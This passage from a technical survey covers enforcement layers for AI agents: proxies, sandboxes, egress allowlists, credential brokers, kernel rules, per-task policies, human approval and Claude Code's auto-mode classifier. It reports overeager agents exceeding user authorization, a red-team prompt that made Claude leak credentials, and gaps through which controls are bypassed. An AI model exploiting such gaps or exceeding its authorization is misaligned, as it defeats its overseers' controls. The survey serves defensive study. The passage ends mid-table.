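### Filtering what the agent receives

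CaMeL and FIDES let sensitive data into the system and then track it. Millstone and colleagues, at the data company Redpanda, instead reduce what reaches the agent. Their method, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), places a proxy between the agent and a service:

1. The platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent cannot choose its own policy.
2. The proxy allows the call, denies it or holds it for an outside decision.
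3. It narrows an allowed request, for example by adding a condition to a search.
4. It removes records, fields or pieces of text from the response before the model receives it.

The shop's key can read every order. When the agent searches for orders, the proxy could add a condition that limits the search to one customer, then remove internal notes from the result. OBPE does not track values from one call to the next, so it would not detect that an account number came from an email. It would stop the refund only if a rule compared the account with a trusted record.

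The data owner sets the maximum access, and each agent's own policy can only narrow it. Millstone and colleagues prove that the order in which rules match does not change the policy plan, that adding a restriction never widens access, and that an agent's policy cannot exceed the owner's limit. The proofs assume, among other things, that every request and response passes through the proxy and that the service applies the narrowed search correctly.

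Removing a field guarantees only that its value is missing from that response, and masking patterns in free text may miss some of them. Hidden data may still influence what the agent outputs.

The study tested OBPE with four models on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for managing work requests. It included 3,621 trials, counting those for several secondary comparisons. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, the answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took place. In the main comparison, the agents' prompts always included written data-handling rules.

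| | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With every scenario weighted equally, the failure rate fell by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). Compared with having no such rules, the prompt rules alone cut exact disclosures in the final answer from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%.

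The fall in fulfilled tasks is partly intended, because the policy was supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two. It was supposed to let only five through unchanged, so the test provides little evidence of how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

Some information still got through. In four trials across all the OBPE configurations, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the number of search results depended on a field that the proxy had hidden. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated service also mishandled some narrowed searches, which broke one of the assumptions behind the proofs. Leaving those trials out changes the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points, but the fault shows that even when a proxy sends the right request, it depends on how another system interprets it.

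### Wrong labels and untracked flows

A flow check cannot correct a wrong label. If the shop labels its order database as trusted but customers can type notes into their orders, an attacker's account number in a note may get a trusted label and pass every check. Labelling the whole database as untrusted would block refunds to the accounts on file.

The AgentDojo evaluation of FIDES did not test this problem, because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels covered every attack in the test. The shop would have to label its data without knowing where the next attack will appear.

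Tracking can also miss flows between correctly labelled data. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter did not account for everything a program's control flow could reveal, and that some of the code around the interpreter was not tracked at all. A denial can also reveal information if the gate's decision depends on the secret it is protecting. If the agent starts another program, the labels are lost unless the operating system tracks them too.

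Costa and colleagues accept one such gap. FIDES controls the direct movement of data but not what an observer might infer from the sequence of tool calls. Closing the gap would mean blocking almost any publicly visible action after the agent reads something private, which they consider too restrictive.

Correct labels do not ensure a sensible decision either. One banking task asked the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted, and the model did not consult them. It classified a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, then changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as a success, and the change broke no policy.

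## Enforcement below the tool call: operating system, network and credentials

CaMeL, FIDES and the Command Gate check each tool call before it runs. If the tool then starts a program, they cannot control what that program does.

The shop's agent has a shell for searching order logs. Suppose it writes a script to count refunds per week. The gate receives two ordinary calls, one to the file-editing tool to save the script and one to the shell to run it in Python. Once running, the script may also delete old logs, start other programs or open a network connection without making another tool call. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), gives this as the reason that checks in the application are insufficient.

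The gate can't always tell what a script will do by reading it, because the script can load more code or take instructions from another file. A check in the kernel is more dependable. A program can calculate on its own, but it needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The same is true of every program it starts, so the check covers the script no matter how many steps separate it from the model.

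### Files and processes

An operating-system sandbox applies the same restrictions to a process and any process it starts. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and bubblewrap, a similar tool for Linux. A typical rule lets commands write only inside the project folder.

The kernel allows or blocks an action based on the process, operation and file path. It can stop the shop's script from deleting logs outside its folder, but it cannot distinguish a correct entry in a refund spreadsheet from a false one, because both are writes to a file that the agent is allowed to change.

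Some files inside the project folder need protection too, because other software runs them or reads its settings from them. NVIDIA's three mandatory controls block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace, and writes to the agent's configuration files wherever they are. The third is needed because hooks and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the settings that launch them can run a program with the user's full access. NVIDIA therefore wants people to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's proposed change.

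The sandbox in Anthropic's Claude Code similarly denies writes to Claude Code's settings, hooks and tool-server configuration. No one can exempt any of these paths individually, but a user can turn off file isolation altogether. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex keeps its configuration folder and the project's version-control records read-only by default. A newer Codex configuration system, which OpenAI's *Permissions* describes as a beta, lets users explicitly override the configuration folder's protection.

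### Virtual machines

A sandboxed process shares a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a kernel flaw could expose everything on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel and file system, and separate software called a hypervisor controls what it can reach outside. NVIDIA recommends this extra layer but does not list it as mandatory.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains why the company uses different isolation for different users. Claude Code relies on the operating-system sandbox and lets users approve exceptions, because Anthropic assumes most of them are developers who can read a shell command. Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, because Anthropic doesn't expect its users to judge such commands. The machine can access only a folder the user selects and a settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only,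 or let the agent edit files without deleting them.

A virtual machine isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, but it does not stop the agent from misusing what is inside the virtual machine. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage the selected folder. If the shop put its order logs there, the hypervisor would not protect them from a bad edit.

Cowork originally ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine, which made the product unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside. It says this had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. But the loop is now part of the trusted computing base, because the virtual machine no longer contains its faults. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the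 virtual machine, partly because some need to reach other programs on the computer. If the shop's refund tool were a local MCP server, the virtual machine would not restrict it.

Isolation can also hide an agent from security teams. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software could not inspect the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this does not replace live monitoring.

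### Network egress

Egress rules restrict outgoing connections. In Claude Code's sandbox they depend on the operating system and a proxy working together:

1. The operating system removes a command's direct route to the network.
2. The remaining route leads to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the hostname of each request with a list of approved hosts, which starts empty.

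A program that ignores the proxy cannot connect to any host, even an approved one. In the shop's graph, deleting the proxy would leave a sandboxed command with no path to the network. The proxy is therefore non-bypassable for connections from sandboxed commands, if the sandbox works as designed and the user has made no exceptions.

By default, though, the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot inspect what a request contains, and it relies on the program to supply the correct hostname. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to reach a host other than the one it names, and recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic where this matters. OpenAI similarly describes one of Codex's checks on the addresses that hostnames resolve to as best effort, and advises adding controls at a lower layer against an attacker who can manipulate those addresses.

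Even a correct hostname reveals little about a request. In one case reported to Anthropic by an outside researcher, Cowork sent a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own service, which had to be on the approved list. The rule checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The company now treats approving a domain as allowing every function available there. If the shop approves its payments service so that scripts can look up transactions, it may also have approved refunds, payouts and changes to bank details.

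Egress limits are most valuable when the model has no reason to refuse. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections work in such a case. Those limits must also cover what the agent can do at approved destinations, as the Cowork incident showed.

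### Credentials held by a broker

Hiding the payments key from the shell also stops legitimate scripts from using the payments service. A credential broker avoids this by keeping the key out of the agent's reach and attaching it to outgoing requests. NVIDIA recommends this approach, and Claude Code's proxy can do it for credentials that the user chooses to mask:

1. The command finds a placeholder where the key would normally be.
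2. It sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key if the request is going to a host approved for that credential.

If a script sends the placeholder to a stranger, the stranger receives a useless string. But if a script asks the payments service for a $5,000 refund, the broker attaches the real key, because the service is an approved destination. The broker keeps the key from being stolen but doesn't stop a script from misusing it, so to act as a gate for refunds it would also have to check the request, as the process in the shop's earlier design does by attaching the key only to approved refunds.

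A broker has to read and alter encrypted traffic and know how each service authenticates requests. Amazon's cloud services, for example, expect a signature computed from the request's contents, so Claude Code's proxy has to re-sign a request after altering it. It cannot re-sign some kinds of request, including streaming uploads, so those requests fail.

Setup mistakes can block a login or expose the key. If the user forgets to enable decryption, the placeholder reaches the service and the login fails, which protects the key. A user can also mask part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked, so commands may be able to read the real key.

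The cloud version of Codex is stricter. It makes secrets available while it prepares the environment, then removes them before the agent starts, so the agent can neither leak nor use them. This works for a password needed only to download software, but not for the shop's refund agent. Cowork gives its virtual machine a limited token for each session and keeps the user's own credentials outside the machine, so an administrator can cancel the token without cancelling the user's access.

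### ActPlane: rules about actions in the kernel

Ordinary sandbox rules concern resources, such as a folder or a host. Developers also give agents rules about actions and their order, such as running the tests before committing code, which a list of permitted folders cannot express. When a sandbox denies an action, the agent often receives only a short error code that does not identify the broken rule. *ActPlane* (June 2026), which grew out of a study of instruction files in 64 software projects, addresses both problems.

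In simplified form, a rule for the shop might read:

```
block     deletion of any file under /orders/logs
if        the process descends from the agent
because   "Refund disputes need these logs. Archive them instead."
```

A compiler converts the rule into a compact table. A small program inside the Linux kernel checks the table when a process opens or deletes a file, starts another program or makes a connection. If a rule matches, ActPlane passes the explanation to the agent, which can then try a permitted way to finish the task.

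ActPlane uses labels to track the agent's influence. A process that the agent starts inherits the agent's labels, so the rule above also covers deletion by a script or by a program that the script launches. Labels also follow data. A process that reads a file of passwords acquires that file's label, and another rule can then block its network connections. This extends information-flow control beyond the harness to programs that CaMeL and FIDES do not track. The tracking is coarse, however, because ActPlane labels whole files and processes and cannot trace individual words to their source. When a process has accumulated too many labels, the researchers suggest starting a fresh subprocess, which clears inherited ones. They also say that an agent cannot remove safety labels imposed by a higher authority, so a deployment would need to distinguish those from the labels that a fresh subprocess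 can clear.

A rule can have three effects. "Block" denies an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" lets the process continue and sends the agent a message. Only "block" is an execution gate in the strict sense. When a model translated 607 rules from real projects, 66% of the resulting clauses used "notify", 29% used "block" and 5% used "kill", so most of the clauses still depended on the agent's cooperation.

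The guarantee also depends on who writes the rule and when. The agent cannot weaken rules loaded before it starts, but it can add restrictions for itself and the processes it launches. ActPlane treats these added restrictions as help for an agent that makes honest mistakes. They don't protect against an attacker who controls the agent, because the attacker could have it add none.

### ActPlane's results

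The main test used 38 rules from 15 projects. For each rule, a coding agent produced two runs that obeyed it and three that broke it: one directly through a tool call, one through a script and one through a command that looked harmless. The researchers replayed each run, let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps, and had a language model judge the outcome. A violation counted as resolved if the agent went back to obeying the rule after the system intervened.

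| Method | Violations resolved (of 114) | Obedient runs wrongly interrupted (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that screens each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three other methods, and 3.2 times as many as its own engine without explanations.

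The engine detected about three quarters of the violations with or without the explanations, but the agent then complied in 98% of detected cases when it received an explanation and 31% when it did not. The headline ratio therefore reflects both enforcement in the kernel and how often the model follows advice. A hostile model might not follow the advice, but it still could not carry out an operation that a "block" rule denied.

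The mix of cases also favoured ActPlane. All the methods performed similarly on direct violations, and ActPlane's lead came mainly from the two indirect kinds, which made up two thirds of the violations. That mix was reasonable for testing hidden routes, but nobody knows whether agents in real use break rules indirectly that often.

ActPlane initially missed 26 of the 114 violations, largely because its rules were too narrow. After the rule-writing model received evidence from its failures and revised the rules once, detection rose from 77% to 95%. The 95% figure comes from the same cases, so it shows that a model can repair a rule, but not how well the revised rules would handle new violations. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18 mistaken interruptions.

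ActPlane's kernel checks added little overhead. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more file and process activity, took 6.5% longer with 32 rules and up to 8.4% longer with 100. No rule fired in these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a denial.

A separate test covered 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead to unsafe actions, such as leaking credentials or tampering with financial records. A model wrote rules from each task's description before the agent began. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

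That 74% is weaker evidence about prompt injection than it may seem. The rule-writer could often find the dangerous file or command in the task description, but a hostile email arrives after the rules are in place, so the shop would get the same protection only if it had anticipated the danger.

ActPlane's benefit for ordinary coding is less certain. The researchers tested 21 of the 217 tasks in OctoBench, a coding benchmark, choosing ones with at least one check that the operating system could enforce. Scores rose by 9.9 points for following the user's request and 9.7 for implementation and testing, but by only 2.8 for the compliance checks.

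Of the 28 unsafe actions that ActPlane did not stop on the workplace tasks, some were harmful chat messages, some put harmful text in files that the agent was allowed to write, and the rest took effect inside another service, for example by changing its database. ActPlane does not inspect file contents, and it cannot follow what a remote service does with a request. A rule that names one program also misses any other program that does the same job, although the kernel can still detect the other program's files and connections. The design assumes an uncompromised kernel.

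### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Deployed sandboxes vary in how much they restrict by default. The table compares Claude Code with Codex on a user's own computer, as OpenAI documented it in June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
| Where commands can write | Project folder and a temporary folder | Project folder and temporary folders |
| Network access | Claude Code asks about each new host | Off |
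| Ways out | Retry outside the sandbox, exempted commands | Request to leave the sandbox, full-access mode |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox after a user switches it on. Even then, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user hides those files. NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking reads outside the workspace.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in file and web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. If the shop used a sandbox rule to hide the payments key from shell commands, the built-in tool for reading files could still open it unless a separate permission rule prevented that. For restricting these parts too, Anthropic recommends other arrangements, such as running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

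When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a classifier decides, or the command runs without review. A user can disable these retries. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code also allows connections to unlisted hosts unless a stricter setting blocks them. If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code runs commands without its protection by default, but a user can make it refuse to start instead.

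Codex's agent can also request permission to leave its sandbox, and either the user or OpenAI's auto-review model decides. Users can turn off both the sandbox and the approvals with a single option, which OpenAI labels as dangerous and advises against. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that the company requires a sandbox for its own staff, allows connections to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

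If users can turn off a sandbox, a company cannot assume that every employee has left it on, even if the agent cannot turn it off itself. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which only advise the agent, from permissions and sandboxes, which restrict it, and adds that managed company policy is the one control a user cannot unset. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, developers can still exempt commands through their personal settings, even when administrators require the sandbox and prevent retries outside it, because Claude Code has no way to lock the list of exemptions. A company that needs a firm boundary would have to place one around Claude Code itself.

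Microsoft applied similar reasoning to Azure SRE Agent, which has tools, a place to run code and access to live cloud systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.) In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026), two Microsoft engineers write that their team limits the agent's permissions, uses short-lived credentials and requires approval for changes. After a year in production, they considered these measures only half the answer, because the agent saves little work if a person has to approve every meaningful step. They moved control into the software around the model so that more actions could run safely without review. They still favour human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

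The engineers assume that the agent will eventually do the wrong thing and warn that a control it can influence is "just one tool call away from being bypassed".

### Coverage and meaning

Controls below the tool call cover more of the ways an agent can cause an effect, but they operate with less information about the effect's purpose. The table shows what the shop's controls could do about four unwanted actions, assuming each control works correctly.

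| Unwanted action | Kernel file rules | Network allowlist | Credential broker | Gate at the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script deletes the order logs | Stop it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A script sends the customer list to an unknown website | Stop it only by hiding the list | Stop it | No effect | No effect |
| A script asks the payments service for a $5,000 refund | Stop it only by hiding the key | Stop it only by blocking the service | Stop it only by checking the amount | No effect |
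| The refund tool pays $40 that the shop does not owe | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stop it only if the order record reveals the error |

NVIDIA suggests that operating system restrictions should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, except as a backup. That is mostly right for keeping an attacker away from files and networks, the aim of its guidance. It does not hold for the shop's refund limit or a rule about running tests first, because a command can break either one while using only files and hosts that the sandbox permits.

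The shop could get both wide coverage and a meaningful check by having the broker decrypt each request and check the amount. But this requires someone to write code to parse the payments service's requests, and that code becomes part of the trusted computing base. Anthropic found that its hypervisors and standard sandboxing tools had been dependable, while the proxy it built itself was the part that failed in the Cowork incident. The shop has one payments service and one limit to enforce, so it could reasonably write and test such a check. A coding agent that uses dozens of services would need a check for each, and its developers will probably use only an allowlist for most.

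## Policy: who or what decides what the gate lets through

A gate enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. Suppose nothing can bypass the shop's gate, and its only rule is to pay any refund up to $100. An agent that sends $99 to everyone who writes in obeys the rule every time. So the shop also needs a good policy, and it has to choose who or what decides what the gate lets through: fixed rules, a policy generated for each task, an employee, or a learned classifier.

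### What a monitor can enforce

Some aims are impossible for any monitor to enforce, however carefully its rules are written. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies mechanisms that watch a program one step at a time and halt it when the next step would break the policy. A later set of slides, *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, gives Anderson's reference monitor as the standard example. Such a monitor can use everything the program has done so far, but not what it will do later or would have done with other inputs.

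Schneider's result is that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens. If a run breaks it, there is a definite step at which that happened, and nothing the program does afterwards can repair it. Three rules for the shop show where the limit lies:

- "No refund above $100 without an employee's approval" is a safety property. The gate can identify the forbidden refund and stop it.
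- "Every customer with a broken mug eventually gets a refund" is not. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so the gate never has grounds to step in. Halting the agent wouldn't pay anyone either.
- "Replies reveal nothing about other customers' orders" cannot be judged from one run. *Enforceable Security Policies* uses information flow as its example of this problem. To know whether a reply depends on a secret, one has to ask what the reply would have been if the secret had been different.

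CaMeL and FIDES enforce a stricter safety property in place of the third kind of rule. They block data with the wrong label, even when it would have revealed nothing.

To enforce a safety property, the monitor must also be able to prevent the step that would violate it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates the actions a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. If the shop promises to answer every complaint within three days, the promise is broken at a definite moment, but a gate cannot prevent this because it cannot stop time from passing.

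Gates for agents usually do a little more than halt, either denying one call and letting the agent try another or narrowing a request, as OBPE does. Even so, a gate can help the shop only by blocking refunds that customers aren't owed, and the shop also wants customers to get the refunds they are owed.

### The rules that developers write

*ActPlane* examines what developers ask of their agents. It takes the instruction files of 64 popular software repositories, most of them AI-agent projects, as they stood on 23 May 2026, and splits the text into 2,116 statements. Of these, 64% were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

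The researchers then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a check would have to examine.

| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of meaning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one keyword to another in code |
| One command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
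| The history of several events | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |

The last three rows add up to 83%, the share that a system could in principle observe. But observing an action isn't always enough to tell whether it breaks the rule. Only 26.4% of the observable policies named every command, path or pattern that a check would need. Another 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a change.

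The rules that are easiest to apply mostly concern file contents. Based on the study's percentages, only about 80 of the 1,361 policies (6%) could be applied as written and also concerned commands, file access, connections or the order of these actions. These are the policies a developer could turn into fixed operating-system rules without first reading the project.

Language models sorted the statements and people checked a sample of 100, so the exact shares are uncertain. The count also gives a rule about code style the same weight as one about the main branch. A few fixed rules may prevent most of the serious damage even if they cover a small share of the statements. For the rest, a person or another system has to supply the missing context.

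### Hand-written rules and the arithmetic of over-blocking

The errors of fixed rules come from the gap between the pattern a programmer wrote and the danger the programmer had in mind.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a checker that extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks. The checker then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

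That rate can produce many false alarms because an agent system can make a great many calls. If a company's agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day, a 1.2% rate means 120 wrongly blocked calls. An employee who spent one minute on each would spend two hours a day on false alarms. If the agents also made one harmful call a day and the checker caught it, 120 of the day's 121 alarms would be false.

The test set is too small to make 120 a firm estimate. Six errors in 500 calls are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 2.6%, or roughly 50 to 260 blocked calls a day. All six came from a single pattern, which mistook ordinary database queries containing "or" for an attack. The rate might therefore range from zero for an agent that never writes such queries to far more than 1.2% for one that compiles reports. Yuan and colleagues suggest an exception for the affected tool, which would remove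 the false alarms but could let through a real attack of that kind.

The perfect score on attacks is no more certain. With 48 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%, and the three researchers assembled the attacks themselves from published techniques. They acknowledge that the patterns may miss new variants.

### Policies written for each task

A fixed rule has to suit every task the agent might receive. That is manageable for the shop's support agent but not for a personal assistant. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a tool that sends money. An assistant needs it when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week" but should not use it when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow the tool in both cases or forbid it in both.

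Sapien, which Google researchers built, has a language model write a new policy for every request. The policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text in an email or on a web page can't influence it. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the policy. If an employee asked for a refund on order 4417, the policy might say, in simplified form:

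```
look_up_order(4417), and remember the result as "order"
then refund(order   = 4417,
            amount  = at most order.price,
            account = order.account)
```

The enforcer tracks how far the agent has got through the permitted sequence and denies any call that doesn't continue it. It would deny a refund attempted before the lookup, or one to an account taken from an email. A policy can also include a narrow question for a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model's answer can only add a restriction, so the fixed parts of the policy still apply if an attacker fools the model. The shop could use its fraud model in the same way, to turn down refunds that the $100 rule would allow but never to approve refunds that the rule forbids.

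For some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", the actions to allow depend on text someone else wrote. Sapien leaves part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the list. An attacker who can edit the list can then influence the policy, but Tiffany and colleagues reply that such an attacker could simply add a harmful task.

Progent, an earlier system, also has a model write a policy for each task, but its rules cover only single calls. According to Tiffany and colleagues, it adapts by showing each tool's output to a language model, which rewrites the rules. This exposes the policy-writer to text that Sapien keeps away from its own. Zhou and Zhang note that, as a safeguard, Progent requires approval before it expands a policy.

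To test Sapien, the researchers assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The model's own refusals therefore didn't affect the result. The researchers compared Sapien with a simpler method in which a model writes a list of permitted tools for each task.

| | Tool list | Sapien |
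|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks ruled out (of 949) | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| AgentDojo tasks lost (of 97) | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| Toolathlon attacks ruled out (of 212) | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The ranges cover four models, but the Toolathlon row covers only Gemini 3.8 Flash. Toolathlon is a benchmark of longer tasks in realistic software. The researchers wrote attacks for Toolathlon that misuse tools the task needs, and a tool list can rarely prevent such attacks. Sapien's policies left about a third of them possible.

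On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against FIDES, but it completed only half of the tasks. Sapien protected less well but completed nearly all of the tasks, although the two evaluations used different models and measured attacks differently.

Most of Sapien's lost tasks come from the isolation that protects it. The policy-writer has to guess what the data will look like, so it may require "London Luxury Hotel" where the database has "London Luxury", or fail to allow a lookup the agent needs. It also writes a loose policy if the request is vague. Writing a policy takes two calls to a language model before the agent starts work. Tiffany and colleagues promise safety "but not liveness", as Schneider's result would suggest. An attacker's text can still persuade the agent to give up, because giving up involves no forbidden call.

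The shop would gain little from this for customer emails. The only trusted request is the standing instruction to deal with them, so every email would get much the same policy. Sapien's designers agree that fixed rules suit an agent with a single purpose.

### Human approval and its fatigue

A person can supply context that no rule contains, and many products ask a person to approve any action they cannot otherwise decide on. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

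A careful reviewer will approve 97% of an agent's proposals if 97% of them are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But it can lead to approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many harmless prompts stop reading them, because each prompt interrupts their work and they have learned that the answer is nearly always yes.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

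The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic was also about to replace the prompts with the classifier. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for either, which matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would have caught 100%. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial test conditions, because all the testers being compared worked under them.

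Fatigue can also lead people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, so an approval step that annoys users enough may provide no protection.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they evidently read them. The shop should therefore ask its employees to approve only the few refunds above $100, and show them the order record with each one. If it also asked them about every $40 refund for a mug, they would probably approve the $5,000 refund out of habit.

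### A classifier in place of the user

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a learned classifier makes most of the decisions that users used to make. It works as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
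2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since the developer can inspect and reverse them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

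Shell commands therefore have to go through the classifier, but project edits do not. The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, without Claude's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude cannot use them to argue for a bad action, and the results because attackers can hide instructions in them. Without this information, the classifier may be unable to determine where a value came from. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked the job up or made it up.

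Anthropic measured the misses and false alarms of an early version at each stage.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless calls a day, the first stage alone would block 850, and the full classifier would block 40. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in exchange for that improvement. There were only 52 examples of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, so the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

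In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Whether to allow the overwrite depends on the current task, as with 9.4% of the observable policies in the *ActPlane* study, and here the context has to be interpreted.

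Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7% after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial cases. Anthropic also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

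Another test provides little evidence that the classifier stops attacks, because the models ignored nearly all of them even without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each model faced them all.

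Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says the mode adds little cost or delay and recommends using it in isolated environments. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Judging a command by its effects

Patterns, guard models and auto mode rely mainly on a command's text, but the command's effects can depend on other files. For example, developers often type "make clean" to delete old build files, but it runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which could include deleting the source code.

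*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, which runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command in the container with the network off, and summarises what changed. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

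The researchers compared Caper with existing systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 coding tasks that can go wrong in a specific way. The second has 102 tasks in which a project's own tool secretly deletes or overwrites files. Each of these has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Decider | Harm on SABER | SABER tasks completed safely | Harm from hidden tools | Safe twins blocked |
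|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (guard model) | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
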